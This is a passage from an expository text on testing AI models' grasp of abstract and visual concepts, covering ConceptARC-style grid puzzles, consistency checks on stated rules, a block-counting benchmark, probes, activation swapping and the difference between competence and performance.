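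Scoring each concept separately showed differences between programs that ARC's total score did not. The two best programs from a 2020 ARC competition had scored 21% and 19% on its hidden puzzles. On ConceptARC, they averaged 51% and 28%. They scored about the same on "Top and Bottom 2D", which concerns the height of objects in the grid (60% and 57%). On "Top and Bottom 3D", which concerns overlapping shapes, the first program scored 50% and the second 3%. People averaged 91% and GPT-4 19%, with three guesses allowed at each test grid.

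Ten puzzles give only a rough score for each concept. The 95% interval for seven right out of ten runs from 40% to 89%, compared with 60% to 78% for 70 out of 100. More puzzles would narrow the interval, but Moskvichev and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, and they doubted that a program could produce interesting variations on a concept without understanding it.

### Generating a hundred puzzles for each concept

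The generator behind ConceptARC-100, from November 2026, avoids this problem because people built the knowledge of each concept into it. Mondorf and colleagues wrote a library of three kinds of parts. A layout sets up the scene, a selector picks out some of the objects or cells, and an action changes them.

For example, a layout might place red dots inside and outside a hollow yellow rectangle. If the selector picks the objects inside the rectangle and the action turns them green, the result is an "Inside and Outside" puzzle. The puzzle becomes "Above and Below" if the selector instead picks the objects above a reference object.

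Each concept limits which parts can go together. For "Inside and Outside", the selector has to depend on containment, while the action can be almost anything. For "Count", the action has to display a number. The researchers checked whether puzzles from different concepts had the same rule by running each puzzle's program on the other's grids. They found five pairs that did and replaced them.

The shared parts also make the puzzles less independent than handmade ones. If a model has trouble with one way of displaying a number, it may fail many of the "Count" puzzles for that reason alone.

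Mondorf and colleagues tested eight open reasoning models, giving them the grids as digits and accepting only exact answers. The table shows the two best models' scores for eight of the 16 concepts. The last column gives Qwen3.5-27B's scores on the original ConceptARC puzzles.

| Concept | Qwen3.5-27B (%) | Gemma4-31B (%) | Qwen3.5-27B, original puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 83.3 | 80.0 | 97.8 |
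| Extend to Boundary | 80.7 | 76.9 | 94.4 |
| Complete Shape | 77.0 | 70.8 | 78.9 |
| Above and Below | 73.4 | 75.3 | 93.3 |
| Inside and Outside | 58.0 | 61.3 | 80.0 |
| Order | 40.3 | 28.3 | 73.3 |
| Same and Different | 36.3 | 44.1 | 95.6 |
| Count | 33.3 | 27.5 | 91.1 |
| All 16 concepts | 63.5 | 58.0 | 86.7 |

On the new puzzles, both models did well when the rule depended on position and badly when it required comparing or counting objects. Gemma scored lower than the other model overall but eight points higher on "Same and Different".

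### One right grid or all ten

Each ConceptARC-100 puzzle has ten test grids, so a model can be scored on whether it gets all ten right, which is a stricter criterion than average accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

If its right answers were spread at random, it would get all ten right in about 1% of the puzzles rather than 23%. Its successes are concentrated in certain puzzles, as we would expect if it finds some rules and misses others. The 23% probably understates how often it finds the rule, because a model that always knew the rule but made a copying error in 5% of grids would get all ten right in only 60% of the puzzles. The 93% probably overstates it, because a wrong rule can produce one right grid.

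The all-correct rate also depends on the number of test grids per puzzle. A model that gets each grid right 90% of the time will pass 73% of puzzles with three grids and 35% of puzzles with ten, so all-correct rates aren't comparable between suites that use different numbers of grids.

Qwen answered each test grid in a separate prompt, so it had to work out the rule ten times. If it got six of the ten grids right, it may have found a different rule in the other four prompts, applied one incomplete rule throughout, or found the right rule but made mistakes applying it. Running the same grid several times would show how much its answers vary by chance. The researchers could also check whether a single wrong rule explains all its mistakes on a puzzle.

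### A missing concept or too few examples

A low score can also mean that the solver had too little evidence to find the rule. VARC, the small network that Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch, solved 17.6% of test grids when it had three examples per puzzle and 77.4% when it had 24. The share of puzzles it solved completely rose from 2% to 58%. Its low score with three examples therefore doesn't show that such a network can't learn the rules.

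Three examples often fit several rules. In the one-row puzzle above, a stranger rule is to choose the rarest colour or, if several tie for rarest, the one with the second-smallest number. This rule fits all three examples but gives 5 for the test grid instead of 2. Adding the test grid and its answer as a fourth example would rule it out.

However, the larger training set had 38,400 examples instead of 4,800, so the network got more evidence about each rule and also eight times as much practice at recognising and drawing shapes. To separate the two effects, the researchers could train the network on 24 examples for half of the puzzles and three for the rest. If accuracy also rose on the puzzles with three examples, general practice would explain part of the gain.

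It is also hard in principle to tell whether a network fails because it lacks a concept or because it has seen too few examples. Someone who already has the concept of a centre will think of the middle cell early and need few examples to confirm it, while a network without that concept has to rule out many more possibilities. An annotator who reviewed the puzzles judged that three examples were enough to infer each rule, but that applies to a solver with human expectations. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and by that standard needing 24 examples instead of three is itself a weakness.

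The VARC result doesn't show why Qwen fails, because Qwen had learned a great deal before it saw the puzzles. The generator makes it easy to test this directly by putting 24 examples in Qwen's prompt. If Qwen's score on "Count" rose sharply, the rule had been unclear. If the score stayed near 33%, Qwen more likely has trouble counting or drawing the answer.

### Old puzzles and new ones

The eight reasoning models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC puzzles and 31% on the new ones, which Mondorf and colleagues judged to be no harder. The originals have been public since 2023, so the models may have seen them in training. Memorised answers would explain why the models scored higher on the originals.

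Memorisation doesn't easily explain why the gap is so uneven. Qwen3.5-27B scored only two points lower on the new "Complete Shape" puzzles than on the originals, but 58 points lower on "Count" and 59 lower on "Same and Different". The original puzzles were all released together, so there is no obvious reason why the model would have memorised the puzzles for some concepts and not others. With only ten original puzzles per concept, some of the unevenness could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference of over 50 points.

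The original "Count" puzzles usually show the number as a separate bar, while the new ones draw coloured bars or stripes over the input grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) noted that the original "Count" puzzles often have tiny outputs, such as a single row, whereas "Clean Up" puzzles require the solver to copy almost the whole grid while removing its errors. OpenAI's o3 scored 80% on "Count", where people scored 61%, but only 47% on "Clean Up", where people scored 89%. If a new "Count" puzzle also requires the model to copy the rest of the grid, a low score may be due to copying errors. Drawing the same counts in both formats would test this.

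Researchers could test for memorisation by applying the original rules to new input grids. Mondorf and colleagues already have programs for all the original rules. If the models had memorised particular answers, they would score lower on the new grids. If their scores stayed high, the new rules or their format would be the more likely cause of the gap, although a model could have memorised the old rules.

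### Right answers from unintended rules

In their study, Beger and colleagues mainly examined the rules behind right answers. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all 480 ConceptARC test grids and asked for the rule in words as well as the output grid. They then sorted the rules into three groups: intended rules, unintended rules that still fit the examples, and rules that don't fit them. Four annotators independently sorted the same 192 rules, and pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of them on average.

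Claude gave the strange rule about the rarest colours for the real version of the one-row puzzle, and the rule happened to produce the right answer. Other unintended rules also used the colour numbers. In one "Above and Below" puzzle, o3 identified the out-of-place cells by their higher colour numbers, but those cells had higher numbers in the two examples only by coincidence.

Some unintended rules are much harder to detect. In a puzzle about a pile of overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by picking the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule works for every example and test grid in that puzzle, but it would fail if the bottom shape were almost fully visible and a hollow shape lay on top.

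When the models received the grids as text and could run code, 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini and 19% for Claude. For people it was 7%, or 9% leaving out the rules the researchers could not classify. But people saw coloured grids, not digits, so they could not be misled by the numbers that stood for colours.

The next table compares how often each model produced the right grid with how often it stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right. The rule figures for text are calculated from the study's breakdown.

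| Model | Right grid, text (%) | Intended rule, text (%) | Right grid, image (%) | Intended rule, image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

With text, o3's grid accuracy was 21 points higher than Claude's, but o3 stated the intended rule no more often. With images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place. Accuracy can therefore overestimate a model's grasp of the concepts with text and underestimate it with images.

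Beger and colleagues also replaced the ten digits that stand for colours with symbols such as "&" and "@" in puzzles from two versions of ARC. GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on the original version and from 23% to 15% on a harder one. The researchers conclude that the model has become too closely adapted to the digits. It may have relied on numerical shortcuts or on having seen the puzzles as digits in training, or grids of symbols may be harder for it to read. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would test whether the particular numbers matter while keeping the familiar format.

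### Whether the model used the rule it stated

A model could find an answer in one way and describe another. To check for this, Beger and colleagues compared each stated rule with the grid that came with it. The two matched in more than 90% of cases for every model, including cases where the grid was wrong. Matches between wrong rules and wrong grids are stronger evidence that the model used the rule it stated, because an explanation made up only to sound plausible would be unlikely to match the mistake in the grid.

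A correct grid is weaker evidence of which rule the model used, because different rules can produce the same grid. If the test row in the one-row puzzle were 9 5 1, both the middle cell and the second-smallest number would give 5. If the model stated one of these rules, that rule would match the grid even if the model had used the other.

The rules also changed from one run to the next. When the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times, each model's rules fell into the same group all three times for only 54% to 56% of the grids. The overall share of rules in each group hardly changed between runs. These results support the claim that o3 often uses unintended rules, but not that it uses a particular rule for a particular puzzle.

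### Five uses of one rule

A stricter approach is to ask for the rule in a form that a computer can run, then compare it with what the model does elsewhere. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five models on the 400 public training puzzles of the original ARC. Besides solving each puzzle normally, a model had to do five things with the rule:

- write a Python program that carries it out
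- decide which of five pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- find an input grid that would produce a given output.

The researchers gave each task in a new conversation, so the model had no access to its other answers. They also wrote 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC, to test the models on material that was not in their training data.

| Model | Right grid, ARC (%) | All five tasks, ARC (%) | All five if independent (%) | Right grid, P-ARC (%) | All five tasks, P-ARC (%) |
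|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 30.2 | 64.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 34.0 | 31.0 | 6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 8.1 | 24.0 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 20.1 | 17.0 | 2.0 |

Kimi produced the fewest correct grids on the ARC puzzles but passed all five tasks about as often as Claude. Measured by accuracy on the usual task, the two models would have been 24 points apart.

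Much of the drop from the first column to the second comes from multiplying probabilities, so the drop alone doesn't show that models often solve a puzzle without grasping its rule. A model that passes each of five tasks 80% of the time will pass all five only 33% of the time if its failures are independent. The third column gives this expected figure for each model, and every model did better. Chance also plays a large part, since GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

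To test whether varied tasks reveal more failures than repetition, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it did all five tasks again, and in 20.2% when it did one typical task five times. Without the task of making up a new pair, the rates were 15.0% and 14.4%. Repeating a single task would therefore have exposed most of the failures that the five tasks exposed.

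Beger and colleagues then looked at cases where a model had written a program that worked on the puzzle's own examples and test grid. On the ARC puzzles, the program agreed with 99.1% of the model's right answers on three of the other tasks and with 21.1% of its wrong ones. Some gap is expected, because only a faulty program can agree with a wrong answer. The 21.1% is the share of mistakes that the model's own faulty program would explain.

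When the five models had written a working program, they still misjudged 7% of the pairs they had to classify, made up a faulty pair 16% of the time, and gave a wrong input grid 10% of the time. They could therefore usually apply a rule they could write down, but not reliably.

A model that made these mistakes may have found a different rule the second time, or found the same rule and misapplied it. Because the conversations were separate, the results don't show which happened. Putting the model's own program in the prompt for the other tasks would distinguish the two explanations. When Ogata and colleagues told models the rule in their simpler animal task, nearly all the models answered almost perfectly.

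The very low P-ARC scores are also hard to interpret because the researchers have not yet formally studied how well people do on the puzzles. They kept a puzzle if at least one colleague produced the right grid. Some "wrong" pairs in the classification task may follow another rule that fits the examples. The models had the most trouble rejecting mistakes made by people, accepting between 47% and 71% of them on P-ARC.

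### Scores on ARC's own versions

Newer models score close to the maximum on the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the puzzles with games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, in which it keeps only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with a setup that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. With the second setup, at its highest reasoning setting, it took fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

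The models in the concept studies are smaller or older than GPT-6 Astra, so Qwen3.5-27B's 33% on "Count" does not predict GPT-6 Astra's score. ARC Prize does not treat a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and goals. A researcher could test whether GPT-6 Astra is still weak on some concepts by running it on ConceptARC-100 and comparing its scores on "Center", "Same and Different" and "Count".

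## Finding where a failure arises

A breakdown by factor shows which items a model gets wrong, but the error can arise at any step between the image and the answer. In a vision-language model, an encoder turns the image into visual tokens, a connector converts them into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. The visual tokens may lack information about a property. The language model may receive the information but not use it, or it may work out the answer but fail to report it, for example by losing its place in a long list.

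Researchers separate these possibilities by making one stage easier at a time, or by looking at what has reached a given stage.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Is the answer too long or awkward to report? | Ask for one part of it at a time |
| Can the model do the task when the property is easy to see? | Draw the same content more simply |
| Does the language model's input contain the property? | Train a probe on that input, or train only the language model |
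| Can the model use the property once it has it? | Supply it as text |

### Counting blocks by colour

The coloured-blocks benchmark from October 2026 includes all of these tests. A model sees two opposite views of an object and must count the blocks of each of 12 colours, with zero for any that are absent. An answer is correct only if all 12 counts are correct. People got 93.3% of the objects right. The best of the 16 models, Gemma4-31B, got 7.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the four commercial models, got 6%.

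Most of the follow-up tests used Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 3.0%. Its individual counts were poor too, so the strict scoring is not the main reason for the low score. The model gave the correct count for only 48.2% of the colours present. Always answering with each colour's average count, rounded to a whole number, would have got 61.5% of them right.

The researchers asked 12 separate questions about each object, one for each colour. Qwen's accuracy on the colours present hardly changed, at 47.5%. This makes it unlikely that the model had the right counts and lost them while writing a long answer. When the researchers merged the 12 answers, none of the 12 open models tested got a single object completely right. The models also reported absent colours more often when asked about each colour separately.

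The prompt included a sample answer with 28 blocks, more than twice the usual number, which could have led Qwen to count too many. But removing the sample answer made no clear difference. With a sample answer of 11 blocks, Qwen correctly counted 58.9% of the colours present, but its score for complete answers was still 5.0%.

Next, the researchers drew each object's blocks as separate flat, coloured squares, with none hidden. Qwen's score rose from 3.0% to 52.4%. In most of the remaining errors, Qwen reported a single gold square as yellow, and counting gold and yellow as one colour raises the score to 89.8%. The model can therefore count a dozen coloured things and report the result in the required format.

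The tile test doesn't show what makes the 3D version hard, because the tile images differ in several ways at once. Nothing is hidden, there is only one view, and the blocks are spread out. Qwen's counts added up to an average of 14.9 blocks per object in 3D and 11.5 with tiles, when the true average was 11.4. In 3D, it may have counted blocks twice when they were visible in both views. A version with two views of the same flat tiles would test this.

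The researchers then trained only Qwen's language model on 800 new objects from the same generator, leaving the encoder and connector unchanged. The language model therefore received the same visual input as before, but Qwen's score rose to 68.6%. That input must have contained enough information to work out the counts for at least that share of objects. The result doesn't show that the model could count the blocks before training, since it may have learned to do so from the 800 examples.

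The trained model still had trouble with a closely related question, which colour is the most common. It answered 35.0% correctly from the images, and 74.2% when the researchers replaced the images with its own counts as text. On objects it had counted perfectly, it scored 40.8% from the images and 99.4% from the text. It therefore understood the question and could pick out the largest number, but often could not identify the most common colour from the image.

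One possible reason for the gap is that the model writes its counts one after another and can go back to the image for each colour, but has to compare all the colours at once to name the most common one without written reasoning. Asking it to write the counts before answering, in a single reply with the images still available, would show how much of the gap this explains.

The untrained models were inconsistent too. When the 12 open models gave the total number of blocks in an object, their answer matched the sum of their own colour counts only 4.0% of the time, no more often than chance. The totals were right far more often than the sums (31.8% against 3.8%), so the models must have estimated the totals in some other way.

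### Recognising something and knowing about it

A similar sequence works for factual questions about photographs. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) first check whether a model recognises what a photograph shows. For a photograph of a pale tussock moth, the model has to answer "yes" when asked whether this is a pale tussock moth and "no" when asked about three other species. A model that guessed each answer at random would pass one time in 16.

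If the model passes but gets a factual question wrong, such as where the moth is native to, the researchers repeat the question with the moth's name in it. A correct answer suggests that the model knew the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture. If the answer is still wrong, the model probably doesn't know the fact.

Vo and colleagues stress that these categories describe test results and do not prove a cause. For example, the recognition check supplies the name to the model. A model might agree that the insect is a pale tussock moth but be unable to produce the name itself, in which case its failure would be one of recognition after all.

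### Reading the counts with a probe

A probe tests whether a model contains information about a property, without relying on the model's answers. To build one, a researcher runs images through the model without changing it and saves the activations, the numbers it computes, at one point in the network. The researcher then trains a small separate model to predict the property from those activations and tests it on images not used in training.

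For the block benchmark, the researchers saved the 169 visual tokens per view that Qwen's language model receives as input. Their probe learned which tokens to weight most heavily and produced 12 counts. After training on the same 800 objects as before, it got all 12 counts right for 65.0% of the test objects. This confirms that the encoder and connector had not lost the information.

The gap between this 65.0% and Qwen's original 3.0% includes the benefit of training as well as any information Qwen failed to use, because the probe had trained on 800 labelled objects and Qwen on none of them. The gap therefore doesn't show that Qwen fails to use most of the visual information it receives. The trained model is a fairer comparison, and it scored 68.6%, slightly more than the probe.

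A failed probe is even harder to interpret, because a low score may just mean that the probe had too few training examples or was the wrong kind of model. The first probes averaged all the tokens from each view and trained on about 80 objects. The one for Qwen's encoder got only 1.5% of the objects right, which would suggest that the counts were missing. The later probe scored 28.0% with 200 training objects, 49.7% with 400 and 65.0% with 800, and its accuracy was still rising.

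### Checks on a successful probe

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason, for example by always giving the most common label. A shuffled-label control measures how well a probe does when there is nothing to learn. The researcher shuffles the labels among the images, retrains the probe, and repeats this many times.

The block researchers did this 1,000 times for each of their simpler probes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a probe on Qwen's encoder scored 0.98 when judging whether an object had a tall column. Only 5% of the shuffled runs scored above 0.60, which is clear evidence that the encoder held this information. The probe for whether an object's outline was symmetrical scored 0.60, just above the 0.58 that 5% of its shuffled runs exceeded. With ten tasks and several encoders, some narrow passes like this would occur by chance.

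In a 2019 study of language models, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns, which shuffling doesn't show. They gave each word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. The labels had no meaning, so the probe could do well only by memorising each word's label.

A control task for the 864-cell suite could assign each cell one of four labels at random. The probe would train on nine images from each cell and be tested on the tenth. Suppose it predicts the shape with 95% accuracy and the random labels with 90%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity, here only five points. Such a probe can memorise almost any pattern, so its accuracy on shape is weak evidence of how the model represents shape. If it scored 30% on the random labels, its success with shapes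 would be much better evidence that the model represents shape in a simple form.

For the blocks, another useful comparison would be a similar probe trained on the image's pixels, which also contain the counts, since people can work them out by looking. If that probe did equally well, the 65.0% would show that the encoder had preserved the counts, but not that it had done any of the counting.

Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the property, because information can be present in the activations without affecting the answer. In a related result, *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao et al., 2026) shows that an intervention can improve a model's answers to spatial questions and keep its benefit when a blank grey image replaces the picture. Such an intervention can't have worked by helping the model use the picture.

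### NoReGeo's geometry probes

In *NoReGeo*, Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues (2026) used probes to investigate why models fail at simple geometry. Their benchmark has 2,500 problems, such as deciding whether two lines are parallel, that a model must solve without writing out any reasoning. They trained probes on CLIP, an encoder that learned from captioned images, for eight kinds of yes-or-no question.

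The paper concludes that a simple probe on an unchanged encoder solves these tasks almost perfectly, but its highest average, 97.4%, comes from a version in which training also changed the encoder. With the encoder unchanged, the average was 92.6% on complete figures and 72.9% on images that showed only the labelled points. The table compares the probe on the unchanged encoder with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the vision-language models in the study, on complete figures.

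| Question | Probe on unchanged CLIP (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Are three points on one line? | 98 | 100 |
| Is this segment a diameter? | 100 | 100 |
| Does the triangle fit in a semicircle? | 96 | 99 |
| Is the shape symmetrical? | 100 | 99 |
| Are two points mirror images? | 94 | 62 |
| Parallel lines, perpendicular lines and right angles (average) | 84 | 63 |

On the first four questions, there is no failure to explain. On the others, the probe did much better than Qwen, but it had been trained on 80,000 labelled figures. It also used a different encoder from Qwen's, so we can't tell from it whether the information reached Qwen's language model. The block researchers avoided this problem by probing the input of the model they were testing.

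The probes' accuracy also depended on how the figures were drawn. The probe that scored 92.6% on complete figures scored 61.4% on images of the points alone, although the questions were the same. Its accuracy on shape symmetry fell from 100% to 49%, no better than guessing. It had learned something about how symmetrical outlines look, not a general test for whether points are arranged symmetrically.

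### Swapping activations between images

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the answer changes. One way is to generate two images that differ in one factor, such as a circle and a square in the same place, and copy activations from one to the other. The researcher asks the model the same question about both images and, while it processes the circle, replaces some of its activations with those from the square. If the answer changes to "square", the copied activations carried the information that determined the answer.

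*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* used this method to trace how visual information reaches the answer. The researchers swapped three groups of activations separately: those for the image, those for the words of the question, and those for the last token before the answer. They measured the effect of each swap on the probability, P, of the second image's answer:

effect = (P after the swap − P for the first image) / (P for the second image − P for the first image)

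For example, if the model gives "square" a probability of 0.02 for the circle, 0.98 for the square and 0.50 after the swap, the effect is (0.50 − 0.02)/(0.98 − 0.02), or 0.5. An effect of 1 means the swap changed the answer as much as showing the other image would.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-4B when the researchers swapped only the activations for the question's words, at every layer. The image activations still came from the first image, so the two sets of activations conflicted.

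| Task | Answers that followed the question's words, drawings (%) | Answers that followed the question's words, photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Say how two objects are related | 98.0 | 91.4 |
| Say where an object is in the image | 0.0 | 89.9 |

When naming an object, the model took the information directly from the image tokens. When relating two objects, it first transferred information from the image to the words of the question, then took the answer from those words. For an object's location, the route depended on the type of image. Listing the possible answers in the prompt led the model to rely more on the words when naming objects.

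The different routes show that the model processed relations and locations differently. They don't show that it compared two shapes, because one shape in the relation drawings always stays at the centre, so the model could have identified the relation from the other shape's position alone.

### Why blocking a route can mislead

Many studies block a connection instead of swapping activations. In one test, the researchers prevented the last token from receiving anything directly from the image. Accuracy on the drawings did not change for any of the three tasks. The swaps had shown that the model normally uses this direct route to name objects, although the blocking result alone would suggest that the route is unimportant.

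The two results are compatible because the model has a second route. To test it, the researchers gave the model an image of random noise and copied in the question's activations from a run with the real image. The model still named every object in the drawings and 81.9% of those in the photographs. The question's activations therefore contained enough information to name the object, even though the model doesn't normally rely on them for this. Researchers can block a route to test whether the model can manage without it, and swap activations to test whether the model uses the route when nothing is blocked.

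The researchers used only pairs in which the model answered both questions correctly, so the swap results describe how the model succeeds, which limits their use for studying failures. To study a failure, one could copy activations from an image the model gets right into a matched image it gets wrong and see which swaps correct the answer.

The block generator would also allow a more direct test. A researcher could change one red block to blue, then swap only the activations for the patches that show that block. If the probe's red and blue counts changed but the model's own counts did not, the model would be failing to use information that the probe can read.

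### Changing a colour inside the model

Researchers can also edit activations without copying them from another image. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, looked for a direction in the activations that stands for each of six colours. To turn red into blue, they measured how far each visual token's activation, h, pointed in the red direction, r. They removed that amount of red and added the same amount in the blue direction, b:

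new activation = h − (h · r) r + (h · r) b

They found a direction for each colour in two ways. First, they trained a probe to detect the colour and took the direction it learned. Second, they averaged the activations for objects of that colour and subtracted the overall average. Both methods used only drawings of coloured shapes. The researchers then tested the directions on 60 photographs, counting how often the model reported the new colour.

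| Source of the direction | Qwen2.5-VL 7B (%) | InternVL2.5 8B (%) | Gemma 3 12B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3.7 | 61.1 | 3.7 |
| Average | 84.7 | 88.4 | 95.7 |

The averages worked well in all three models. In one example, Qwen described a red rose as blue. The probes' directions almost always failed in two of the models. Savietto and colleagues attribute this to probes learning whatever separates their training images, which may not be what the model uses.

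That explanation fits the results, but the edits may also have differed in size. The formula moves only as much as the activation already has in the probe's red direction, so it barely changes activations that point only slightly that way. Repeating the test with edits of equal size would show whether the probes had found the wrong directions or the edits were just too small.

### Similar representations and mistakes

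Savietto and colleagues also used averaged directions to study errors. They found a direction for each of 36 combinations of colour and shape, such as a purple heart. Combinations that shared a colour or shape had more similar directions. The researchers then showed the models 2 to 40 coloured shapes and asked whether a particular one was present.

They sorted the images by how similar the target's direction was to that of the most similar other shape. As similarity increased, accuracy fell in all three models, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present. The models tended to miss a purple heart among similar shapes, or to report one that wasn't there when the image contained, say, a purple star and a blue heart.

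These correlations do not show that overlapping directions cause the mistakes. An image with more shapes is more likely to include one that resembles the target, so crowding may explain part of the decline. A crossed design that varied the number of shapes separately from their similarity would remove this problem. The similarity scores also largely reflect whether two shapes share a colour or a form, which is visible in the images without examining the model. Because the researchers averaged accuracy over groups of images before calculating the correlations, the relationship also looks stronger than it would for single images.

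A second experiment gives better evidence that the internal measure adds information beyond distance on the colour wheel. Three models had to pick the closest of several coloured squares to a given colour. The similarity of the internal directions predicted a model's confidence better (correlations of 0.78 to 0.84) than distance on the colour wheel did (0.60 to 0.66). It was only slightly better on average at predicting which square a model would choose (about 72% against 70%), and slightly worse for one of the models.

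### How grid puzzles group inside models

Researchers can also look for structure in a model's activations without choosing a property in advance. Mondorf and colleagues did this by examining which ConceptARC-100 grid puzzles produced similar activations. The puzzles grouped more by the operation needed to solve them, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, than by concept. Puzzles that involved moving objects often grouped together even when they came from different concepts and had quite different rules.

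Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the models have learned general representations of these operations. If so, a model might treat "recolour what is inside the box" as more similar to "recolour the tallest object" than to "remove what is inside the box".

The comparison between operations and concepts is somewhat uneven, though, because half of the 16 concepts, such as "Extend to Boundary", are mainly about what to do to the objects. The others, such as "Inside and Outside", are about which objects to choose. A clearer comparison would use only puzzles about choosing objects and combine each way of choosing them with each operation.

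The groups might also reflect how the grids look. When a rule removes objects, the output has fewer coloured cells than the input, whatever the concept. A model could detect this difference without representing "remove" as an operation. Grouping the puzzles by simple measurements, such as the change in the number of coloured cells, would show how much of the pattern these visual differences explain.

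This evidence is also only correlational, because similar activations do not show that the model uses the similarity to solve the puzzles. A researcher could test that with an activation swap, copying activations from a puzzle that requires recolouring the objects inside a box into one with the same grids that requires removing them. If the model then recoloured the objects instead of removing them, the copied activations would have carried information about which operation to apply.

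## What the results do and do not show about understanding

People who test a model usually want to conclude more than its score shows. They may conclude that a model that fails lacks the concept, that a model that succeeds has it, or that a result on drawings also holds for photographs. Any of these inferences can be wrong, and many disputes about whether models "understand" start when someone makes one too quickly.

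### From a failure to a missing concept

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics to machine vision. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does in a particular situation. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies know something about gravity, since in puppet shows they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air, but they still drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

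Firestone describes three ways to stop such limits from distorting a comparison between people and machines:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Changes to an image that are too small for people to see can make a network call a cat a dog. When researchers made the networks look through a model of the human retina, the changes that still fooled them made the cat look doglike to people too.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some networks label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", but they have to pick from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the networks more often than chance.
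- **Fit the test to each.** People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch gets slightly too small, and then they suddenly fail. Networks seemed to get worse gradually, but researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. With patches chosen to suit the networks, the networks failed suddenly too.

For vision-language models, common limits of this kind are resolution, wording and answer format. Shapes can shrink before they reach the model, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better when prompted to think step by step, and o3 had trouble drawing grids even when it had found the rule. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require a specific output format, which can itself be hard for models to produce. They recommend testing that skill separately and allowing retries. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* also cites evidence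 that the extra demands of a task can hide what a model can do.

Firestone answers the objection that this reasoning can excuse any failure. Each excuse has to be tested, and a failure that survives the tests is stronger evidence. In Firestone's example, nine small convolutional networks failed on same–different problems. Giving the networks human limits wouldn't have helped them, because people found the task easy. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and the images were simple. Even ducklings can learn similar tasks. Firestone concluded that the difference between people and these networks was probably deep.

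That conclusion was reasonable for those nine networks, but it didn't hold for neural networks in general. Funke and colleagues got a larger network to solve the same problems, and CLIP transformers later applied the relation to new kinds of object. A failure that persists under fair testing is therefore good evidence about the tested models and their training, but much weaker evidence about what other models could learn.

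The title *Vision language models are blind* overstates the paper's results in another way. The original paper compared the models, at worst, to "an intelligent person that is blind making educated guesses". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected in a July 2024 blog post that trouble with seven tasks, mostly simple geometry, doesn't justify such a sweeping conclusion. The models scored well above guessing on average, which supports his objection. Willison still thought the failures were useful to know about.

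*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces such overstatements to the idea that a mental ability is either fully present or absent. On that view, one clear difference from people would prove that a model lacked the ability, but if abilities come in degrees, a failure shows only a limit of that ability.

A model can contain a reliable mechanism and still fail. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, give four reasons: the mechanism may never become active, it may work from the wrong input, less reliable mechanisms may outweigh it, or the model may have too little computation to finish. Their main example is a small model that Vafa and colleagues trained on Manhattan taxi routes. It nearly always produced legal turns, but its routes sometimes implied streets that couldn't exist, and it did much worse when forced to take detours. Vafa and colleagues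 concluded that it was far from having learned the street map. Later work recovered an accurate map from the model's activations and traced the errors to the step that tracks the taxi's position.

A passenger would get lost either way, but the repair would differ. This model needs a better way to determine its location, whereas a model without a map would need to learn one.

### From a high score to a concept

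A high score rules out only rival rules that give wrong answers on some items. CLEVR's later history shows how much a high score can leave unresolved.

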